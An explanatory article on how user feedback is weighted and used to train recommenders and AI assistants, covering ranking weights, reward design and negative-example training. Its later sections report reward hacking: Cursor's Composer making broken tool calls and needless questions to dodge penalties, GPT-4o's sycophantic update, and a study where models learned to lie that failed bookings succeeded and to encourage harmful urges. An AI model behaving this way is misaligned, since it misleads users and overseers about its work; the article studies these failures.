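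An angry reaction could warrant a positive or negative weight because it doesn't show what the person is angry about. Someone who reacts angrily to news of a hospital closure may be glad to have seen it, while someone else may be angry that Facebook showed them an insult. If the two cases are about equally common, a positive weight rewards the insult and a negative weight penalizes the news. A weight of zero avoids both errors but ignores the signal. A designer could keep some of the signal by surveying people who reacted angrily and fitting separate weights for different subjects.

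Weights also influence what people post. Milli and colleagues quote leaked Facebook documents in which European political parties complained that a change to the ranking had pushed them to post more negative messages. A weight that was right for last year's posts may be wrong once people write posts to exploit it. X has a label for posts that push people to reply, and according to its description, predicted replies to those posts don't count. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active, because one switch was missing from the public code.

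### Signals that should not offset each other

A weighted sum lets any reaction make up for any other. With X's August weights, raising the chance of a like by 10 percentage points adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a reply by 1 point. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) argues that this helps unreliable sources, whose posts attract quick reactions more than considered ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4% for high-credibility ones.

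One simulation rebuilt Twitter's 2023 ranking using tweets about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights barely reduced the advantage of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Penalizing posts with too few predicted replies and quotes reduced the advantage much more, with no loss of engagement. These results come from a simulation that treats replies as a sign of thought, whereas Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies on X are arguments. Either way, no choice of weights in a sum can guarantee that a post meets a minimum standard.

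The same applies to serious negative feedback. If a designer thinks no number of likes should make up for a credible risk of harm, a separate rule should block posts that carry that risk. X has a system of such rules alongside its ranking, with stricter rules for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

### What zero means

In a simple ranking, the zero point is arbitrary because adding 10 to every score leaves the order unchanged. It matters when the system uses the scores for anything else. Cursor Tab, for example, compares a suggestion's expected reward with the reward for showing nothing, which is 0. If the rewards for acceptance and rejection were both raised by 1, every suggestion would have an expected reward above 0, and the tool would interrupt the user constantly.

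X's feed also depends on its zero point, because it multiplies scores after adding them up. For example, posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If post B came from such an account, this discount would raise its score from −0.059 to −0.044 and move it up the feed. X avoids this by first rescaling negative totals into a narrow range just above zero, which keeps those posts in order and below all others.

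The zero point has its largest effect when the system can influence how long an interaction lasts, since a longer interaction collects more rewards. Suppose an assistant earns 1 for solving a problem, plus a fixed amount for every turn of the conversation:

| Reward per turn | Gives up after 1 turn | Solves it in 4 turns | Solves it, then chats for 10 more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
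| +0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −4.6 |

With a small positive reward per turn, the assistant does best by prolonging the chat pointlessly. A small negative one favours finishing promptly, but below about −0.33 the assistant does best by giving up. A negative per-turn reward can also arise unintentionally. If complaints count as −1 and praise as +1, the follow-up messages that Peng and colleagues classified average −0.16, so an assistant trained on the total could get a higher reward by discouraging people from writing again.

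Knox and Stone (2012) met this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, where they studied people who trained a software agent to reach a goal by rewarding and punishing it. The trainers gave more reward than punishment, and reaching the goal ended the task, so agents that took future rewards into account could earn more by going round in circles than by finishing.

The discount factor, γ, determines how attractive the circles are. It sets how much a reward counts when it arrives one step later. An endless series of rewards of 0.1 is worth 0.1 ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 10, far more than a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but with γ = 0.5 it is only 0.2. Knox and Stone's agents did better with low discount factors. But a short-sighted agent relies on the trainer to judge each move by where it will lead, which most users of an assistant aren't trying to do. It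 is usually safer to give an assistant one reward for the whole conversation, based on whether the person got what they needed.

### Feedback that arrives late

An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from an accurate judgment if the designer attaches it to the wrong action. Human trainers take a moment to react, and by then the agent may be doing something else. Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER, divides each reward among recent actions according to how likely it is that the trainer was responding to each. Suppose reactions take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, with every delay equally likely. If the agent switched from turning to moving forward 0.4 seconds before the trainer gave the reward, turning gets two-thirds of the reward and moving forward gets one-third.

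User feedback can arrive days after the output it concerns. A programmer may undo an edit the following week, and a customer may learn only on payday that a refund failed. The designer should give every output an identifier and record it with any later event that refers to that output. Matching feedback to outputs by time alone is unreliable when someone has used the service twenty times in between.

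Slow negative feedback makes new versions look better than they are. Suppose programmers eventually undo 20% of a coding assistant's edits, half of those within a day and the rest within a week. A version released yesterday shows an undo rate of 10%, and last week's version shows 20%, although they are equally good. Slow positive feedback has the opposite effect. The designer can compare both versions one day after each edit, or divide the early figure by the share of feedback that usually arrives by then (10% ÷ 0.5 = 20%). The division assumes that people take as long to find the new version's mistakes as the old one's. Cursor's five-hour training cycle is too short to catch slow failures, so those failures need a separate check.

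Some feedback, such as a return visit, applies to a whole session. Giving every video in the session the same credit rewards poor videos that appeared beside good ones. To find the effect of one video, the service can show it in a random half of sessions and compare return rates. Even with 5,000 sessions in each half, an increase from 60% to 62% is only about two standard errors from zero. Tests this large are practical for a type of video or a ranking rule, but not for every video.

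### A checklist for setting weights

1. For each reaction, write down what it could mean and whether survey answers support a positive or negative weight. If they support neither, look for a context in which the meaning is clearer, or set the weight to zero.
2. Compare predicted with observed rates, especially for rare reactions. If the model predicts 10 reports in 10,000 views and people make 4, correct the prediction before changing the weight.
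3. Fit initial weights to survey answers, and give less weight to reactions that the model predicts poorly.
4. Multiply each weight by typical probabilities to see how much the reaction contributes. The weight alone can be misleading.
5. Double and halve each rare prediction and see how many of the top items change. If many do, collect more data or limit how far that prediction can move the score.
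6. Take out of the sum anything that other reactions should not be able to offset, and give it a rule of its own.
7. Calculate the total reward for giving up, finishing promptly and dragging the interaction out. Finishing promptly should win.
8. Set a waiting period for each signal, and compare versions only when their feedback has had the same time to arrive.
9. Test a few sets of weights on random groups, keep counting the people who leave, and ask the rest later whether they are satisfied.
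10. Record who approved each change and which outcome it was meant to improve, and repeat the tests when people start producing content to suit the weights.

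## Training a model on negative examples

In a ranking formula, a negative weight predictably lowers the score of any post that people are likely to report. Training a model on rejected outputs has less predictable effects, because each rejection changes parameters that also shape the model's other outputs, including ones that nobody complained about.

### Why a rejection teaches less than an example

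Suppose a request has 1,000 possible answers, the model gives them all the same probability, and only one is right. Showing the model the right answer provides about 10 bits of information, while showing it a wrong one provides about 0.0014 bits because 999 candidates remain.

A rejection is much more useful when the model is very likely to give the rejected answer. If a support assistant quotes an expired refund policy in 60% of its replies, training it to stop could fix more than half of them. But a rejection doesn't show the model what to do instead, and the assistant might start quoting a different wrong policy.

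### Two ways to make an output less likely

Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to a rejected output. Training can make that output less likely by minimising log *p* or by maximising log(1 − *p*). These objectives differ in how strongly they push down the output's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The strength of the push is 1 − *p* for the first objective and *p* for the second.

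| Probability of the rejected output | Force when minimising log *p* | Force when maximising log(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Minimising log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the unwanted output, pushes harder as that output becomes rarer, and the loss has no minimum. Each tenfold reduction in *p* improves the loss by the same amount, whether from 10% to 1% or from 1% to 0.1%. Maximising log(1 − *p*) instead pushes less as *p* shrinks, because there is little left to gain.

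*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) applied the fading version, log(1 − *p*), to language models, one word at a time. This version can penalise correct words more than the mistake itself. Suppose an assistant wrongly writes that a warranty lasts "three years", having given "three" a probability of 0.40 and then "years" 0.98. If training penalises every word of the answer, log(1 − *p*) pushes "years" down with more than twice the force it applies to "three", although "years" was fine. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that penalising punctuation and other near-certain words this way can destabilise training. Minimising log *p* initially pushes harder on the wrong word, with forces of 0.60 on "three" and 0.02 on "years", but it keeps pushing "three" down long after the model has stopped using it.

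### Where the freed probability goes

Probabilities must add up to 1, so the other outputs gain whatever probability the rejected output loses. Minimising log *p* also raises the logit of every other output in proportion to that output's probability, so the logits of the most likely ones rise the most. The table shows one large training step on a model with four possible replies, where a force of 1 changes a logit by 1.

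| Reply | Before | Penalise D with log *p* | Penalise D with log(1 − *p*) | Penalise A with log *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.4% | 70.1% | 59.7% |
| B | 19% | 13.1% | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| C | 10% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

When training penalises D, a reply that was already rare, D's probability falls by less than one percentage point, while the probability of A, the most common reply, rises by more than ten. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which nobody had criticised. When training penalises A instead, A's probability falls and the probabilities of B, C and D all rise, as a designer would hope.

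*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It proves that such a step always raises the probability of the most likely other output, and shows that the effect is worse the less likely the penalised output was. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole answers. Many such steps can make a model give much the same reply to every prompt. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (2024) notes that language models quickly collapse when training simply raises log *p* for good answers and lowers it for bad ones.

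Having a good answer to set against each bad one doesn't solve the problem. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on pairs of answers, compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before training, called the reference model. It minimises

−log σ(β × margin)

where σ is the curve that turns any number into a probability, β sets the strength, and

margin = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

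The loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer falls from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 0.5%, the margin grows and the loss falls. But the model is half as likely to give the preferred answer, and 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that this probability can move to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

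*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the effect in a small language model. Training with DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.35, as intended, but it also lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.90, making them about 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's top choice rose by 5.85. Because rejected answers fell further than preferred ones, the margin between them grew, and a designer who watched only the margin would have thought that training was going well.

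### Keeping the model close to where it started

One remedy is to charge the model for drifting. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, maximise

α × (average log *p* of accepted outputs) − (1 − α) × (average log *p* of rejected outputs) − β × drift

where the drift term (a KL divergence) grows when the model gives much less probability than the reference model did to something the reference often produced. It would protect replies B and C in the example. With α = 0, the method learns from rejections alone. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the drift term is necessary for learning from negative examples, though not from positive ones. It has to be strong enough to preserve the good outputs, but too much of it would preserve the bad ones as well.

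Another option is to stop pushing when an answer is already rare. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the rejected half of the margin by

σ(50 × (*s* − 0.10))

where *s* is the typical probability of a word in the rejected answer. At *s* = 20% the multiplier is 0.99, so training proceeds almost as usual, but at 5% it is only 0.08. In the same small model, the log-probability of preferred answers then rose by 1.17 instead of falling. The margin grew by only 8.5, against 14.5 with ordinary DPO, so a smaller margin went with a healthier model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) puts a similar brake on training that has no preferred answers at all. Its authors designed it to make models forget unwanted material.

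### Dislikes as labels and as inputs

A large recommender usually works in two stages, retrieval, which picks candidates from the whole catalogue, and ranking, which orders them. Retrieval models mostly learn to predict what people will engage with next, so a dislike often has no influence on which candidates they pick. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, added a "not-to-recommend" loss to this stage. Training maximises the log-likelihood of recommending the items people engaged with and of not recommending the ones they rejected, which for a single item comes to

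log *p* if the person engaged with it, and log(1 − *p*) if they rejected it

The method needs only a log of individual reactions, explicit or implicit, and not pairs. It worked in live experiments on a large commercial recommender. Because the force on a rejected item equals *p*, the loss acts mainly on items that the model was likely to recommend. This makes the loss stable, but in a catalogue of millions, where nearly every *p* is tiny, a dislike may need a large weight to have any visible effect.

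In that method, a dislike is a label, something the model learns to predict or avoid. A dislike can also be an input, part of the history from which the model predicts the next reaction. An input affects predictions as soon as it enters the history, whereas a label has no effect until the next training run. With skips as inputs, the designer also doesn't have to decide what a skip means, since the model can learn from other people's histories what tends to follow one.

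Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev (2025), in *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns*, trained one network on the items each person liked and another on those they disliked. The two share a single description of each item. Training minimises

error in predicting the next liked item + α × error in predicting the next disliked item + β × similarity penalty

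where the penalty grows when the model's prediction resembles items that the person disliked. The method needs ratings, or viewing records with a cut-off. For one film service, watching less than 15% counted as a dislike.

The usual tests count only how often the next item a person liked appears in the top ten recommendations. Ivanova and colleagues also report how far this exceeds the rate for disliked items, so the second rate follows by subtraction:

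| Training data | Liked films in top ten | Disliked films in top ten | Liked toys in top ten | Disliked toys in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, without the ratings | 16.8% | 18.4% | 12.8% | 17.0% |
| Liked items only | 15.9% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Both, in separate networks | 17.2% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 6.9% |

A recommender that treats every interaction as a sign of interest puts disliked items in the top ten more often than liked ones. Most of the improvement over this comes from leaving dislikes out of the training data. Using them as negative examples instead helped the recommender find more of what people liked, but it also recommended slightly more disliked items than leaving them out did. The same happened on the two other datasets. For toys, the method also found fewer liked items than the model trained on every interaction as interest. The method uses dislikes only in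 training, so a new dislike doesn't affect recommendations until the next training run.

Cheng and colleagues added skipped items to users' histories and tested when this helps. Recent skips helped more than skips picked at random from a person's past. Histories made up half of skips worked well in every case they tried. When they assigned the positive and negative labels at random, the model did much worse than one with no skips, so a designer who isn't sure which events are negative may do better to leave them out.

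The broadest approach uses every item that people saw but didn't click as a negative label. *RedMall* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) does this for shopping on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. In live tests, clicks on advertisements rose by 0.59% and the value of sales from recommendations by 1.08%. The new system differed from the old one in several other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the negative labels.

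### Predicting why someone will object

Explicit dislikes are so rare that a model has few to learn from. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) puts them at about 0.3% of all interactions. The researchers worked with the video service Tencent News and collected about 1,000 cases in which people had written why they disliked a video. They sorted the reasons into offensive or upsetting content, dull content and disturbing images.

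They then trained a language model that can also read images to predict whether a person will dislike something and why. The reward comes in steps, for instance 0.5 for correctly predicting whether the person will object, another 1.0 for choosing the right kind of reason, and more if the explanation uses words similar to the person's. Scoring stops at the first wrong answer, so the model can get some reward before it masters the hardest part.

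Tencent News used the system to remove videos that a user would probably object to. The share of videos that drew a dislike fell from 0.61% to 0.35%, and the share that users quickly skipped fell from 23.7% to 14.3%. These are large changes for a recommender, though the test covered selected users over a few days.

The filter probably removes many harmless videos too. On a test set in which about one video in five had drawn an explicit complaint, the model flagged 81% of those videos, and 71% of all the videos it flagged had drawn complaints. This implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 8% of the rest. In a feed where only 6 videos in 1,000 draw a dislike, a model with those error rates would catch about 5 of them and wrongly flag about 80 others. On a news service, the filter could also hide important news, because "negative events" are among the reasons for disliking a video, and the dislike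 rate can fall even if people are missing that news.

### Learning from unpaired thumbs

Ratings of an assistant rarely come in pairs. One person presses thumbs-down on an answer about tax, another presses thumbs-up on a poem, and DPO can't use either. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, devised a method for such data, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). For each answer, let

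*r* = log(new ÷ old probability of the answer)

and let *z* be an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall. Training maximises the sum of

thumbs-up: λ₊ × σ(β(*r* − *z*))

thumbs-down: λ₋ × σ(β(*z* − *r*))

where λ₊ and λ₋ are weights. Since σ flattens out at both ends, the force fades once an answer has become much more or less likely than it was. With β = 0.1 and *z* = 0, it drops below 3% of its initial strength when *r* reaches −50. For a 200-word answer, that means each word has become about 22% less likely.

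When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, which amounts to minimising log *p* for bad answers and maximising it for good ones, the model's score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%. The curve also makes training nearly ignore examples that strongly contradict the model. This helps if someone pressed the wrong button, but it can discard the correct ratings that would have improved the model most.

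Users may give far more ratings of one kind than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ₊ × number of thumbs-up) ÷ (λ₋ × number of thumbs-down)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 thumbs-up and 10,000 thumbs-down, λ₋ could be 1 and λ₊ between 10 and 15. Where avoiding harm matters more than producing excellent answers, they suggest a ratio below 1. In one test, they threw away 90% of the good examples, adjusted the weights in this way, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs.

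With the same data, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems and DPO scored 40.0%. A fairer test of unpaired feedback used only one answer to each prompt, which cut the data by 72%. An AI judge preferred the resulting KTO model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margins of error are nearly 4 points, so KTO performed at least comparably to DPO.

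The researchers made these examples by splitting up existing comparisons, not by collecting thumbs ratings from people using a product, so the tests don't include the selection bias of real ratings. The weights balance positive and negative feedback, but if annoyed users rate responses on some subjects more often than on others, a model trained with KTO will learn that pattern too.

### Pairing old complaints with new answers

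*DRIFT*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, starts from complaints in real conversations and has the model being trained write the good answers those conversations lack. It draws on 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT. Another model had labeled 12% of them as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. The procedure has four steps.

1. Warm up the model on 491 pairs in which a person complained about one answer and was satisfied with its revision.
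2. For each of about 11,000 other complaints, show the current model the conversation, including the complaint, and ask for a better answer.
3. Train with DPO, using the new answer as preferred and the one that drew the complaint as rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model.

The table gives scores for two Qwen2.5 model sizes. WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, and the AlpacaEval scores are corrected for length.

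| | WildBench, smaller model | AlpacaEval, smaller model | WildBench, larger model | AlpacaEval, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 39.7% | 55.1 | 43.6% |
| After the warm-up | 49.1 | 42.1% | 54.9 | 45.8% |
| After one round | 50.6 | 40.3% | 57.3 | 47.5% |
| After two rounds | 51.7 | 42.7% | 58.3 | 44.9% |

Nearly all of the gain on WildBench came from the complaints, while most of the gain that remained on AlpacaEval after two rounds came from the 491 warm-up pairs. The paper's headline gains for the larger model, 7.61% on WildBench and 12.29 points on AlpacaEval without the length correction, come from a separate experiment that involved no users and in which GPT-4 scored the answers.

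Two competing methods did worse. One paired answers that had satisfied people with the model's own outputs, which it treated as rejected. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. The other had the model write both answers, one with the complaint in view and one without. With the full data, the model ended slightly below its starting point. According to the paper, pairs of self-written answers become too similar to learn from, whereas pairs that include a real failed answer stay clearly different.

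That contrast may not be the one the user had in mind. ChatGPT wrote the rejected answers and Qwen wrote the preferred ones, so training can widen the margin by moving away from ChatGPT's style without fixing the fault. Consistent with this, *DRIFT* worked nearly as well when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the complaints. The method also never checks that a new answer is better than the old one. If the complaint was unreasonable or the model repeats the mistake, the model learns nothing useful from the pair.

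### Checking that the system responds

A lower loss doesn't tell a designer whether someone who presses "dislike" will see a difference. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because the person keeps watching other things and the catalogue changes. Wang, Halpern and colleagues built a simulation that compares how the recommender responds to different user actions. A designer could run such a test by copying one person's history, adding a different last action to each copy, and counting what the recommender would show next. For example (the numbers are invented):

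| Last action added | Same channel, per 100 recommendations | Same topic, other channels | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 20 | 72 |
| Watches a cookery video to the end | 12 | 25 | 63 |
| Watches it, then presses dislike | 9 | 21 | 70 |

Pressing dislike cancels only most of the interest that watching the video had suggested. The person sees 3 fewer videos from the channel and 4 fewer from the topic than in the second row, but they would have seen even fewer of both if they had never opened the video. Comparing dislikes only with completed views would hide this. Wang, Halpern and colleagues found that the new loss made their recommender more responsive by their own measure.

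### Outside tests of YouTube's buttons

Outsiders can't rerun a company's recommender, but they can run experiments on its users. For its *Quantitative study*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 22,722 volunteers between December 2021 and June 2022. A browser extension randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups and added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube for all but one group. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback for each group, and in a control group it did nothing. These five groups saw the same button, so they should have rejected similar videos.

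Mozilla counted a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video that the person had rejected. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model trained on their judgments classified the rest of some 163 million. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of bad recommendations that each kind of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented | Left, for every 100 without feedback |
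|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 57 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 71 |
| Dislike | 12% | 88 |
| Not interested | 11% | 89 |

*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the findings and said the method didn't account for how its controls work. The objection has some merit, because a person who rejects one video may not want YouTube to hide everything similar. Mozilla accepts that a single press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and adds that people's later viewing could justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often YouTube ignored a request. The comparison between buttons is more reliable, because Mozilla used the same definition of a bad recommendation for all of them.

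A later audit found a much larger effect than Mozilla's 11%. Liu, Wu and Resnick, whose survey found that many people had never heard of "Not interested", built up an interest in an assigned topic on YouTube accounts and then tried to remove it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video. Mozilla's figure covers both places and comes from real people with mixed histories, who kept watching whatever they liked. So the button can remove most recommendations for an artificial interest from the homepage, but it seems to do much less in ordinary use.

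YouTube has since changed the feedback controls on Shorts, its short videos. In June, Android Authority's *Is your YouTube Shorts 'Dislike' button missing?* (2026) reported on a test that moved the dislike button into a menu. YouTube then announced that it was removing the button from Shorts in favour of "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel", which it calls more precise. PPC Land reports that YouTube based the decision on experiments in which simpler controls made it easier to give specific feedback, but that it didn't disclose how large or long the experiments were. Both remaining options are in the three-dot menu. Users' feedback may be clearer, but they will probably give less of it because it takes more taps. Neither audit tested this arrangement.

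### How far one complaint should reach

A dislike could apply to the video, its maker or its topic. Hiding only the video is nearly always safe, but the person may have to keep making the same complaint. Hiding more risks removing things they enjoy. "Don't recommend channel" worked best in Mozilla's study, perhaps partly because it makes clear how much the user wants hidden.

When the person doesn't specify, their history can help. Suppose that someone has watched 41 cookery videos, including two from one channel, and dislikes one of those two. People typically dislike 2% of videos. A simple estimate treats that average as if it came from ten earlier videos:

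estimated dislike rate = (dislikes + 0.2) ÷ (videos watched + 10)

This gives 1.2 ÷ 12 = 10% for the channel and 1.2 ÷ 51 = 2.4% for cookery. The recommender should show less of the channel but as much cookery as before. For a user who had watched only that one cookery video, the estimate for cookery would be 11%, and the same press would reasonably count against both the channel and the topic.

Sometimes a user objects to something in a video rather than to its maker or topic. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a woman who liked food videos and animals saw a video of people barbecuing rabbits and complained that it was cruel. Hiding food videos would have removed videos she still liked, and hiding the channel would have left her exposed to similar scenes elsewhere. Her complaint applies to cruelty to animals, even in a wildlife clip, but not to baking videos. A short follow-up question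 ("This video, this channel, this topic or something in it?") would often identify the objection better than a model's guess.

Using one person's dislike as a training label for a shared model changes the model for all users, while using it only as an input changes just what that person sees. The designer should therefore ask for more evidence before using a complaint as a label, such as the same objection from many people. Even for one person, a broad restriction needs an end date, or the system should occasionally retry what it excluded, as it should with any option it has dropped.

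## How systems learn to avoid bad ratings or attract good ones

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Twice the agent learned to avoid penalties without writing better code, once by making broken tool calls and once by asking questions when it should have been editing. Both behaviours resulted from ordinary decisions about which cases to count and how to score them.

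Jackson and colleagues write that before each release, Cursor tests the retrained model to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse. In the live comparison mentioned earlier, slightly more edits survived and there were fewer complaints. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor's Composer calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor removed cases with invalid calls from the training data. An invalid call could therefore never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

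The other failure was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward comes from the edits it makes, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but editing never came to score higher than asking, so the editing rate fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward function.

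Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of success, and the designer scores a success +1 and a failure −1. The expected reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so any action that scores 0, even a useless one, has a higher expected reward than trying the edit. The table shows how two repairs to the reward function affect this task. The numbers are invented because Cursor hasn't published its reward function.

| What the agent does | Broken calls dropped | Broken calls penalised | Questions also scored by the final result |
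|---|---|---|---|
| Edits at once | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Makes a broken tool call | No penalty | −1 | −1 |
| Asks a useful question | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Asks a pointless question | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

Penalising broken calls stops the system from using them to avoid bad ratings, but it can still ask pointless questions, which score higher than an edit. In the last column, the designer waits for the edit that follows the question, scores that edit, and subtracts 0.1 for the interruption. A useful question raises the chance of success to 70%, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3. A pointless one leaves the chance at 40% and scores 0.1 less than editing straight away. The designer must also score the tasks that users abandon after a question. If the data leaves those tasks out, the system can learn to avoid bad ratings by asking questions that drive users away.

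A system can do better by getting a case dropped from training than by scoring 0 on it. Many training methods compare each reward with an average and make an action more or less likely according to the difference. If the average over all tasks is 0.5, the risky edit falls 0.7 short of it and a question scored 0 falls 0.5 short, so training makes both less likely. A dropped case has no effect, as though its reward had been exactly average. The broken call therefore gains the probability that the other actions lose, even though it never earns a reward. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls deliberately, but training would have the same effect if the first few were accidents.

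A reward of 0 for doing nothing can be reasonable, and Cursor Tab relies on one. The agent's exits caused trouble because nobody had decided what reward they should get.

Avoidance can also make the usual measures look better. Suppose an agent's edits survive 80% of the time on 500 easy tasks and 40% of the time on 500 hard ones. If it attempts all 1,000 tasks, 600 of its edits survive, or 60%. If it stops editing on the hard tasks, 80% of its edits survive, but it completes 200 fewer tasks. It also stops collecting feedback on hard edits, so it has little chance of improving at them. The rise in surviving edits that Cursor reported would be more informative with a count of the edits each version attempted, which the company didn't give for that comparison.

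Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes other habits that appeared during training on simulated tasks. The model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and adds rewards or penalties to correct them. This works only for behaviour that somebody notices, and each new penalty changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

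### The GPT-4o update

Good ratings can also distort training. This happened when Meta trained a model to earn "love" reactions. The best-known case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial in its own tests. Besides weakening the main reward signal, as described earlier, the new signal from thumbs ratings probably added to the shift directly, OpenAI believes, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. A small change in weights can be enough, as in this invented example:

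| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer overtakes the frank one once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total, even though each answer's scores on the two signals stay the same.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI A/B tested candidate versions of ChatGPT on a small share of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back daily. HH also did well in automated tests. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations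 and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Users soon complained of absurd flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began a full rollback on Monday.

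The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, among other things, and the update had trained the model on thumbs ratings. If people reward flattery when they rate, both the training and the test will favour it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

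The cause of the change is less clear. OpenAI established that the model had become more sycophantic after an update that included the new signal, but said only that each change "may have" played a part. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but also described thumbs ratings as something the company already used to teach its models, so it's hard to tell how much was new. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more definitely that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

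Neither account describes an experiment that separates the causes. With three changes, OpenAI could have trained eight versions, one for each combination, and measured sycophancy in each. The rollback doesn't separate the causes either, because it removed every change at once. It restored a version from March that, judging by a post from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was also too sycophantic. So the April signal can't be the whole explanation, though it probably made things worse.

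### An experiment with simulated users

The year before, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what such training could do in the worst case. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, a second language model rated its replies as those users might, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations with KTO, the method for unpaired ratings. They used four settings:

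| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Wants a flight or similar, but the booking tool fails | To claim success or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks about a divisive topic and reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

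The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had shown almost none of it at the start in any setting except advice. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting resembles Composer's problem. The simulated user can't see the tool fail and tends to give a bad rating if the assistant mentions the error. The model learned to avoid that rating by saying that the booking had gone through, asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book.

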